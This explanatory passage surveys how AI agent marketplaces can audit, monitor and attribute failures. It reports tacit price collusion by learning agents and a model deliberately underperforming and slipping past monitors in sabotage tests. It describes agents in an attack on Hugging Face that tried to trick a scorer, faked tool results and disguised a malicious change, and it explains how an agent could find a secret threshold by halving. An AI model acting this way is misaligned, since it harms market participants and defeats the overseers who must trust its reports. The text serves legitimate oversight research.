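Here t is the time since the agent's last audit, and μ is higher for agents with more economic power. An agent that fails an audit drops to a lower tier of permissions. If μ is 0.01 and t is in days, the chance of an audit is 1% on the first day and 9.5% on the tenth, and the chance of at least one audit within the ten days is 42%. If μ is 0.05, the ten-day chance is 94%. Baxi's scheme is theoretical. Its re-tests measure whether an agent still resists pressure and follows constraints, so they might not detect a carefully hidden fraud.

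### Simulations of the Adaptive Accountability Framework

Alqithami tested a full cycle of monitoring and correction in simulation. The Adaptive Accountability Framework logs what agents do and applies CUSUM tests. When a test raises an alarm, the framework estimates which agents are responsible and then intervenes. It can reduce a responsible agent's rewards or "patch" the agent by adding a component that blocks forbidden actions.

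The agents played two games. In one, they requested shares of a limited resource, and a very large share counted as a violation. In the other, they paid into a common pot, and a contribution below a minimum counted as a violation. Alqithami varied the number of agents (10, 50 or 100), the size of the penalty, the way rewards were shared, how much the agents could see, and the proportion of hostile agents (0%, 5% or 10%). This made 324 combinations. Alqithami tested nine methods (the full framework, four partial versions of it and four alternatives) on each combination with ten random seeds and three replications, for a total of 87,480 runs of 2,000 steps each.

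Hostile agents began their attack at step 200. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and the middle half of delays ranged from 39 to 177. If each of 100 agents acts once per step, the median delay allows 7,100 actions before an alarm. Compared with no oversight, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the combinations, with a median relative reduction of 11.9%. The agents' total reward barely changed.

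The framework still left most violations in place. In one standard test of the resource game with 50 agents and no attackers, the violation rate fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. Nearly all the benefit came from patching. Versions that only detected violations, or that intervened without identifying who was responsible, did no better than no oversight. The reduction was also smaller in larger groups. With 500 agents, it was 1.5% without attackers and 4.1% with them.

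One of the alternatives was a hard limit on forbidden actions, which made violations impossible. When a rule can be defined this precisely, a market is better off blocking the action than monitoring for it. An auditor is more useful when a breach is hard to define in advance, but these games did not include such breaches.

The agents were small programs that learned by trial and reward, and each action was a number. They did not negotiate or justify their actions, and they left no written reasoning for an AI judge to read. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an auditor would understand a language-model agent's conduct, or whether such an agent could persuade the auditor to drop an alarm. Patching also assumes that the auditor can alter an agent, which would rarely be possible if another company owned it. Alqithami acknowledges that the workload was synthetic and leaves to future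 work the problem of attackers who falsify the evidence of cause and effect.

### Collusion without messages

Some breaches appear only across many transactions. Suppose three agents offer to label a buyer's 10,000 records, and all three quote $2,000. Each quote is permissible by itself, but the buyer may be paying too much if the sellers are avoiding competition. Buyers can also avoid competing with each other. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which purchasing agents agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount.

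An explicit agreement of that kind might leave messages for an auditor to find, but agents can also coordinate through prices alone. Suppose n sellers offer identical goods, share a monopoly profit M equally and can see each other's prices. One of them could undercut the rest and take the whole of M for one period. If the others would then cut their prices until nobody made a profit, the high price is worth keeping when

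(M/n) / (1 − d) ≥ M, which means d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Here d is how much a seller values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. Two sellers need a d of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. The sellers don't have to send messages, because a price cut is both the threat and the punishment.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning programs could arrive at this arrangement by themselves. Their agents used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps a table of how well each one works in each situation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the pricing game and found that when one such agent cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large. The agent that cut first lost money as a result. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover this conduct.

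Evidence from real markets suggests the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations with a single local rival, which found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. It also cites repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Language models can reach high prices without being told to collude, according to a study by Fish and colleagues (2026) that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that a mixture of patient and impatient agents should find high prices harder to maintain, because an impatient seller has more reason to undercut. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that prices in such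 experiments can rise by about 22%, but by only 7% to 10% when the agents differ.

Tran and Yu test directly whether anyone is enforcing high prices, since the prices alone do not prove it. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by, for example, 10%, and compare its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. Both versions use the same random seeds, so the forced cut should be the only difference. The response counts as enforcement only if the rival cuts its price by more than ordinary self-interest would explain, because even a seller that cares only about current profit matches 29% to 44% of a competitor's price cut.

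Of nine language models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. Others kept prices high for reasons unrelated to their rivals, such as a tendency to fix on particular numbers. A small model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish cuts. When trained against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts, which was enough to enforce high prices in four of nine training runs. Pairs of agents from the two kinds of training could earn the same profits, so an auditor could not tell them apart by profits alone.

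A marketplace would find this test hard to run, because it would need working copies of agents that belong to other companies. Reading the agents' written reasoning might be easier, but an AI judge could miss collusion even when that reasoning is accurate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine models in markets with two or three sellers and found that honest reasoning and competitive prices did not go together. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, while the model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level.

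Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) summarises research in which a ban in the prompt did not reliably prevent collusion, while an enforced rule worked in the same markets. In simulated auctions with many buyers and sellers, monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced coordination.

### Screening the whole market

A marketplace operator who sees every transaction can look for collusion without access to the agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the market as a network, with agents as points and transactions as the lines between them. If money passes from A to B to C and back to A, the agents may be trying to fake a trading history. Supposedly independent sellers whose prices always move together may be fixing them.

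Similar prices can also have innocent causes, so a screen for price-fixing has to remove these first. For bids, it could work as follows:

1. Collect the bids that each agent made for comparable jobs.
2. Use public information, such as the size of the job and the deadline, to predict each bid.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual bid, which leaves the part that public information does not explain.
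4. Calculate how closely these unexplained parts move together for every pair of agents.
5. Group the agents with unusually high correlations and send their records to an AI judge or a person.

Comparing pairs of agents can reveal collusion that an auditor would miss by studying each agent alone. Suppose two agents bid for a dataset, the higher bid wins, and each bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $3,000. If the bids are independent, the expected winning bid is $2,000. If the agents always bid the same amount, it is $1,500. Each agent's bids, taken alone, have the same distribution in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that when agents coordinate this way, using a new shared signal each round, a test of one agent's bids flags a colluder no more often than an honest bidder.

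The coordination may even be unintentional. Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models, each with three different prompts, in simulated auctions. Two agents that used the same model made slightly correlated bids, while agents that used different models did not. Two competing firms could therefore underpay a seller because they both license the same model.

Real markets contain so much innocent correlation that a screen may miss an effect of this size. Xu and colleagues studied bids from auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Honest pairs' bids were so correlated that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above 0.5, roughly ten times what the shared models produced in the experiment. More data did not lower this limit. The base-rate problem also returns in large markets. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs,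 and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag nearly 25,000 of them even if nobody colluded.

Xu and colleagues recommend counting how many independent decision-makers a market has. In their data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. A marketplace that links agents to their owners could make this count directly and also record which model each agent uses. The count would show where competition is weak but would not establish that anyone had broken a rule.

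### Circuit breakers

An auditor may detect a serious problem before it can tell who is responsible. A circuit breaker slows or stops trade when a measure of risk crosses a threshold, even if the responsible party is still unknown. Tomašev and colleagues list possible triggers, including volatile prices, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, and one group capturing an unusual share of resources.

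Tomašev and colleagues propose a graduated response. The market might first raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act. It might then restrict one part of the market, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, analysts classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full trading resumes. They also want any system that stops an agent to track the work it has delegated. Otherwise the marketplace could stop the seller's agent while the labelling agent carried on and ran up a bill.

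Alqithami's framework has a similar safeguard. If three separate groups of alarms occur within 300 seconds, the framework freezes the agents' learning and alerts a human operator. The restriction ends automatically when the violation rate falls below its seven-day average. After a week with many violations, that average would be high, so the market could return to normal operation with its problem unsolved.

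Unnecessary halts are harmful because they affect everyone in the market. A breaker that checks the market every minute and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would trip by mistake about ten times a week. An attacker might also trigger a halt on purpose, for example to stop a rival from delivering on time. If a halt made the labelling agent miss its deadline, the contract would have to specify whether the deadline moved or the seller was in breach.

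### Secret thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the market should hide the exact conditions for intervention from the agents and change them over time. An agent that knows the limit is 100 transactions a minute can avoid intervention by making 99. They compare hidden conditions to financial audits and would also withhold details of the monitoring system from everyone who trades in the market.

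Secrecy makes the auditor harder to hold to account. If the marketplace freezes the seller's $2,000 under a rule it won't reveal, the seller cannot show that the auditor misapplied the rule or treated a competitor more leniently. An honest seller also won't know what to change to avoid another freeze. Hidden thresholds would also make selective enforcement harder to notice if someone gained improper control of the oversight system, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues themselves raise.

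A secret threshold may not stay secret for long either. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000 transactions a minute and every excess brings a visible response, an agent can find it in about ten attempts by repeatedly halving the range. Someone with many accounts could spread the attempts among them. Alqithami more safely assumes that attackers already know the thresholds, and relies on penalties larger than their possible gains. But those penalties apply only after an alarm, so they offer little protection against an attacker who stays just below the limit.

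Random checks avoid part of this conflict. A marketplace can publish its rules and the probability of an audit, as in Baxi's formula, and keep secret only which cases it will check. An agent that knows the formula still cannot tell whether its next breach will be audited.

If a threshold does need to stay hidden, the marketplace could commit to it in advance by publishing a hash of the threshold and a long random number at the start of each month. Without the random number, anyone could find the threshold by hashing every plausible value. If the seller contested a freeze, the marketplace would give both numbers to an arbiter in confidence. The arbiter could check them against the hash to confirm that the threshold was in place before the sale. The arbiter would still have to decide whether the threshold was reasonable, and the seller would have to argue that point without knowing what the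 threshold was.

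## Explaining an agent's conduct and tracing a failure to its cause

Once the marketplace has frozen the $2,000, all three companies will want to know what went wrong. Someone can read the reasons the agents gave, or work out from the record which action led to the bad delivery. Both are called explanations, but they can disagree. For example, the seller's agent may write that it checked the labels before delivery, while its trace contains no tool call that opened the file.

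An auditor needs both the agent's stated reasons and a causal account of the failure. Stated reasons are quick to read, help the auditor decide where to look, and may be the only evidence of whether an agent was careless or dishonest, but the auditor has to check them against the record. A party that loses a dispute mainly needs the causal account and the rule the arbiter applied, because it can contest those. For example, it might show that the file changed after leaving the seller.

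A regulator needs to know which causes recur across many cases, because its remedies apply to a whole product or market. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has asked AI companies to collect this kind of evidence by logging agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigating the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

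### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's stated reasons match what produced its action. An auditor can sometimes test it by changing the input. Suppose the labelling agent files a customer's message under "complaint" and explains that the customer asked for a manager. The auditor deletes that request and runs the agent several more times. If the label never changes, the request was not necessary for the decision, and the stated reason is at best incomplete.

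A related property, monitorability, is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Even if every sentence in the chain of thought is accurate, an auditor will still miss a breach if the model leaves out the reasoning that would reveal it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a news site, puts one measure of this control at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out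 sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. But Astra's system card, the technical report on the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those evaluations include conditions in which the company did nothing to influence what the model revealed.

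Clean reasoning is weaker evidence of innocence when an agent is less monitorable. Suppose one in ten flagged agents has cheated, honest agents never write anything incriminating, and 80% of cheats reveal their cheating in their reasoning. Clean reasoning lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to about 2%. If only 40% of cheats reveal it, the probability falls to about 6%. A confession is useful in either case, but the auditor should still check it.

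Future models may reveal even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of the model's internal processing before it writes the next word. Several worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says its own results show the need for audit methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

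### Explanatory Equilibrium

One such method is to make agents state their reasons as claims that someone can check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed financial trades and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. Only the trader knew the true risk of each trade and whether it was meant to reduce an existing risk or to speculate.

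With each proposal, the trader sent a pair (c, t). Here t is a short explanatory text and c is a set of typed claims, meaning claims in a fixed format such as a number, a category, or yes or no. There were four: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within bounds, and how confident the trader was. The risk manager then followed this procedure:

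1. It audited the proposal with probability q, checking B of the four claims, chosen at random, against the true facts.
2. If the claims passed, it approved the trade. If any failed, it rejected the trade.
3. If there was no audit, it relied on the typed claims and gave the free text no weight of its own.
4. If a borderline proposal lacked checkable claims or an audit was inconclusive, it rejected the trade. It could still approve a trade whose reported figures were comfortably within the limits.

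The audits are meant to make lying unprofitable. Suppose the trader gains V if a forbidden trade goes through and loses L if an audit exposes it, which happens with probability p. If a false report costs no more to write than an honest one, lying doesn't pay when

(1 − p)V − pL ≤ 0, which means p ≥ V / (V + L).

About half of the 1,000 trials in each setting had borderline trades, which complied with the rules but came within 8% of a limit. Without claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of the borderline trades when it never audited and none when it always did. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. At q = 0.3, the two agents' combined payoff on these trades averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. In every test reported, at most 1.2% of approved trades broke the rules.

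Bańka and Chudziak's results give little support for their claim that the threat of audits kept the trader honest. Claims worked just as well without audits, with a combined payoff of 1.64. In the main setting, V was 1 and L was 2, so deterrence required a detection probability of at least one third. At q = 0.3, that probability could not exceed 30%, so a lie would have earned the trader at least 0.1 on average. In a test with more temptation, where V was 2 and L was 1, a lie would have earned at least 1.1 on average, but only 0.4% of approvals were bad. The trader seems to have passed up profitable lies, which a more ruthless agent might not do.

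Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test agents that exchanged only free text, so the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the typed format. The auditor also always had access to the correct answer, and each interaction lasted a single round.

In the sale, the marketplace could require the seller's agent to state whether it used a subcontractor, whether it passed on the 5% limit, how many labels it checked, and how many of those were wrong. An auditor could check the claim about the limit against the signed instruction, and the number of wrong labels by rechecking some of them. If the seller gained the full $2,000 from a bad delivery and the marketplace audited 30% of deliveries, the penalty would have to be at least $4,667 to deter lying, even if every audit caught the lie. If audits caught only half the lies, it would have to be about $11,333.

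### What counts as the decisive error

Even if every claim is true, the delivery may still be bad, and someone then has to find the cause. Research on failure attribution usually looks for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it as follows. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ(i,t). The original action was a decisive error if

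Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several actions meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest. This is a convention, since correcting a later action would also have saved the run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different one. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to catch such errors misses it, they blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. The culprit can therefore depend on the convention, so a marketplace would need to choose one before any dispute arose.

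### Results on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of logs from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The teams were answering questions that required work such as searching the web or reading files. An algorithm had assembled most of the teams for particular questions, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose runs could exceed 100 steps. It took three experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

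Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to an AI judge, using three methods. In the all-at-once method, the judge read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step remained. With GPT-4o as the judge, the all-at-once method found the right agent most often (53.5% on average), and the step-by-step method found the right step most often (14.2% on average).

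Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on parts of the same benchmark. The table lists the best score in each column, and these scores may come from different models or methods.

| Logs and judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-built teams, random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
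| Algorithm-built teams, GPT-4o (2025) | 54.3% | 25.5% |
| Algorithm-built teams, best recent model (2026) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Hand-built team, random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Hand-built team, GPT-4o (2025) | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Hand-built team, best recent model (2026) | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The 2026 percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs. If so, 39.3% is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between 24% and 58%. The improvement over 2025 is large enough to be believable, but the test is too small to rank the leading models.

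Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the decisive step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In a log with 100 steps and five agents, a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as long as the same agent acted in both. A judge also needs the whole log to compare the agents, but it tends to miss details in a long text, which makes the exact step harder to find. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three of the 2025 methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Approximate answers were easier to get, and the all-at-once method came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the hand-built team's logs.

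The results were also more reliable across many cases than in any single case. All three methods correctly identified which member of the hand-built team caused the most failures. That could be enough for a regulator deciding which product to inspect, but it would not help a seller who was wrongly blamed for one delivery.

### What better records and methods add

Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs by three agent systems. It includes each agent's inputs, tool results and configuration, and the software needed to rerun the task.

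When the judge could search the full traces and knew the right answer to the original task, it named the correct agent in 65.9% of cases and the correct step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The larger relative loss for steps makes sense, because an agent's output may look wrong only to someone who knows what the agent was told. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspect points raised the full-trace figures slightly, to 66.7% and 33.3%.

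The judge with full traces also did worse when it wasn't given the right answer, identifying 59.1% of the agents at fault and 26.1% of the steps. An auditor in a market will often lack the right answer, because the parties may be arguing about what the correct result was. Human experts don't fully agree on the cause of a failure either. Chen and colleagues' annotators initially scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

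Other researchers have built specialised tools. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes *AgenTracer*, a small language model trained on 2,500 failed runs with labelled errors. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, then looks for steps that don't fit the pattern around them. It reports higher step accuracy and lower cost than methods that rely on a language model's verdict. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads through later steps. It also reports a gain, although its step accuracy is still well below its agent accuracy.

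All three were tested on the same Who&When logs, which come from agents that were trying to cooperate. The three might do worse on commercial disputes, where an agent may have a reason to make another agent's step look like the mistake.

### Looking inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that name the wrong step nevertheless contain the information needed to find the right one. This is a question for interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. They used seven small models whose internal values, or weights, are public. As a model read a log, they recorded its internal state at the end of each step as a list of numbers, x. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

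s(x) = w · x + b

Training sets w and b so that known decisive errors score highly. On a new log, the probe's prediction for the decisive error is the step with the highest score.

On logs from algorithm-built teams, the probes found the right step in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model. Asking the same models directly, with the best of three methods, found it in 11.1% to 23.8% of cases. On the hand-built team's logs, the probes were right in 17.9% to 28.6% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 17.9% for direct questions.

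Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the models' answers. They identified components that tended to focus on the faulty step, and others that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. Passing the location of the suspected step between them raised step accuracy above that of every direct method for all seven models, on both sets of logs. The gains suggest that when a model answers wrongly, it can still contain useful information that someone could extract.

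An arbiter should still be wary of such evidence. A probe can detect a pattern the model never used, and it may respond to wording that often accompanies mistakes rather than to the mistakes themselves. These probes were also wrong more than half the time, and the best recent models did better simply by answering the question. A losing party would find a probe's score hard to challenge because it comes with no reasons.

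The probes also examined the judge's model rather than the agents that had failed. To probe the labelling agent, an auditor would need its weights, which the agent's owner may not have if it rents the model from another company. Even with the weights, a probe might suggest which step was faulty but would not establish why the agent took it.

### The METR inquiry

Benchmarks consist of separate failures by small teams of agents. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

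OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 traces that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could trace instructions through the group by matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

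The evidence for the agents' motives came mostly from their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, reports in a summary with the same title that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They believed that the scorer would read their traces and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents' stated reasons therefore rested on a false belief, which only someone who knew how the scorer worked could recognize. Finding the cause also required knowing about the tasks, because the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

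The investigators checked for gaps in their evidence by picking 100 random messages and searching the traces for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the traces covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A marketplace could check a buyer's logs against a seller's in the same way.

At least 96 of the traces, or about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had faked. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out more subtle tampering. They also thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered entries on the message board, but could not rule that out either.

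They could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it to research. They therefore could not do the kind of test that the definition of a decisive error requires, such as removing one message from an agent's history and checking whether the agent would still have joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well the company's safeguards had worked.

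The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. A third reviewed an agent that had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent for a second review, it said the first review might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

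GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. METR thinks nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. The main sequence of events is better supported than any single account of why an agent acted, because it rests on many messages and traces that support each other.

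### Who caused the bad labels?

The invented sale is small enough for an auditor to test the possible causes directly. Suppose the records are customer messages, and 16 of the 24 labels the buyer rejected are for messages that both complain about a product and ask for a refund. The buyer wanted these labelled "complaint", but the labelling agent chose "refund request". The fault might lie in the buyer's definitions, the labelling agent's work or the seller's failure to check that work.

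The auditor can find some leads in the agents' stated reasons. The labelling agent may have written that the definitions did not cover mixed messages, which would suggest that the buyer was at fault. The seller's agent may have written that it checked a sample, and the auditor would compare this claim with that agent's trace.

The auditor can also rerun the job on the buyer's 200 sampled records, changing one thing at a time. The table shows invented results for two versions of the sale. In one, the buyer's definitions did not mention mixed messages. In the other, they clearly placed such messages under "complaint", but the labelling agent ignored that rule.

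| Change in the rerun | Definitions had a gap | Definitions were clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 wrong | 24 wrong |
| The seller tells the labelling agent about the 5% limit | 23 wrong | 23 wrong |
| The buyer adds a rule for mixed messages | 8 wrong | Rule already present |
| A different agent does the labelling | 23 wrong | 6 wrong |
| The seller's agent checks all 200 labels before delivery | Finds 8 errors | Finds 24 errors |

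If the definitions had a gap, they were the main cause of the bad delivery. Another labelling agent would have made much the same choices, and a check by the seller would have found an error rate of only 4%, because it would have used the same incomplete definitions. The seller's failure to check may have broken the contract, but it didn't cause the bad delivery. Under both Zhang and colleagues' convention and Chen and colleagues', the failure traces to the buyer.

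If the definitions were clear, the two conventions place the fault with different agents. The labelling agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' convention because it made the earliest decisive error. Under Chen and colleagues' convention, the fault lies with the seller's agent if checking the labels was its job, because a check would have revealed a 12% error rate in time to fix the labels. Under either convention, who should pay still depends on the contracts and the law.

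The auditor should repeat each rerun, because an agent may give different answers to the same input. It should also use more than 200 records if the result is close to the limit. Eight errors in 200 records are consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 8%, so they don't prove that better definitions would have kept the error rate for the whole delivery below 5%.

The labelling agent's owner may refuse reruns, or may have replaced the model since the sale. The auditor would then have to rely on the log and the disputed labels. That might be enough for the 16 mixed messages, since a person could check in a few minutes whether the buyer's definitions covered them.

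## Escrow, challenges and escalation

If the seller already has the buyer's $2,000, the buyer must recover it from a company it may know only through an agent, even when the cause of the bad labels is known. Escrow avoids this problem because a third party or a program holds the money until certain conditions are met. The buyer and seller still have to agree in advance who may contest a delivery, by when and at what cost.

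### From delivery to ruling

Tomašev and colleagues outline such a procedure in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They call it optimistic, because the market presumes that a delivery is good unless the buyer challenges it in time. Both sides post a bond, and the loser forfeits it. With bonds of $500 and a challenge window of three days, the invented sale would go as follows:

1. Before work starts, the buyer pays $2,000 into escrow and the seller adds its $500 bond.
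2. The seller's agent delivers the 10,000 labels, and the window opens. If the buyer does nothing for three days, the escrow program sends all $2,500 to the seller.
3. The buyer finds 24 errors in its sample of 200 and challenges the delivery on the second day. It posts a matching bond, so the escrow now holds $3,000.
4. A program runs the checks that need no judgement. It can count the records, compare the file's hash with the one the seller signed, and repeat the random selection of the sample.
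5. If those checks don't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the 24 labels are errors under the contract.
6. The escrow program carries out the ruling. If the buyer wins, it gets back its $2,000 and its bond, and the seller forfeits $500. If the seller wins, it gets the $2,000 and its bond, and the buyer forfeits $500.

If the buyer discovers the errors after the window closes, the seller keeps the money. Tomašev and colleagues propose still lowering the seller's reputation score, so that the seller has a reason to correct the work.

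They leave open how long the window should be, how large the bonds should be and who receives a forfeited bond. A long window gives the buyer time to find subtle errors but ties up the seller's money. Subcontracting complicates the choice. If the labelling agent also gives the seller three days, and the seller takes one day to pass the labels on, the seller's right to challenge expires a day before the buyer's. If the buyer complained on that last day, the seller would have to pay for the labelling agent's mistakes. The seller therefore needs a longer window from its supplier than it gives its buyer.

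A full refund is also a blunt remedy when about 88% of the labels are right. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for agents that default on a job. The market auctions the job again, and the defaulting agent pays any increase in price. If a second seller charged $2,300 for the $2,000 job, the first would owe $300.

### What the bonds deter

Whether the buyer should challenge depends on p, its chance of winning. Suppose filing costs $20, win or lose. A win recovers $2,000 and a loss costs the $500 bond, so a challenge pays on average when

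2,000p − 500(1 − p) − 20 > 0, which means p > 520/2,500, or about 21%.

This assumes that the marketplace keeps the seller's forfeited bond, that the faulty labels are worthless to the buyer, and that the buyer cares only about its average gain from this one sale. If the labels were instead worth $1,200 to the buyer, and it had to delete them after a refund, it would gain only $800 by winning. It should then challenge only if its chance of winning exceeded 40%.

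A dishonest buyer can make the same calculation. If it received good labels and could secretly keep using them after a refund, a false claim would be profitable on average if the panel had more than a 21% chance of siding with the buyer. Bonds of $2,000 would raise that threshold to 50.5% but would also exclude honest buyers that cannot tie up that much money.

Now suppose the seller can save $600 by skimping, for example by hiring a cheaper labelling agent and skipping its own check. An adverse ruling costs it the $2,000 payment and the $500 bond. Let g be its chance of losing if it has skimped and h its chance of losing if it has done the job properly. The bond deters skimping when

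2,500(g − h) > 600, which means g − h > 24 percentage points.

This assumes that a winning seller gets none of the buyer's bond, that guilty and innocent sellers spend the same amount defending a claim, and that the seller has no reputation to protect. Wrongful rulings weaken deterrence because a seller can lose even when its work is honest. If every delivery went to a panel that ruled against 50% of guilty sellers and 30% of innocent ones, honest work would lower a seller's chance of losing by only 20 percentage points, and skimping would be profitable.

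Both g and h are calculated over all deliveries, including those that nobody challenges. Suppose a better panel rules against 90% of the guilty sellers it sees and 10% of the innocent ones. If buyers challenge 25% of bad deliveries and 2% of good ones, g is 22.5% and h is 0.2%. The gap is 22.3 points, so skimping is still profitable despite the panel's accuracy.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

Prediction markets already settle large sums this way. On Polymarket, people bet on real-world events, and for most bets someone must establish what happened before the winners can collect. Polymarket relies on UMA's optimistic oracle, a service that supplies facts about the world to blockchain programs.

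According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A first dispute leads only to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's digital tokens debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote. A disputed bet takes four to six days to settle.

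Only people who have locked up, or staked, their tokens can vote, and their votes count in proportion to their stake. They vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24, so nobody can copy a large voter. An outcome needs at least 65% of the staked tokens. Those who voted for another outcome, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority. UMA calls this a Schelling point mechanism, after the idea that people who can't coordinate will choose the answer they expect others to choose. The designers expect that answer to be the truth.

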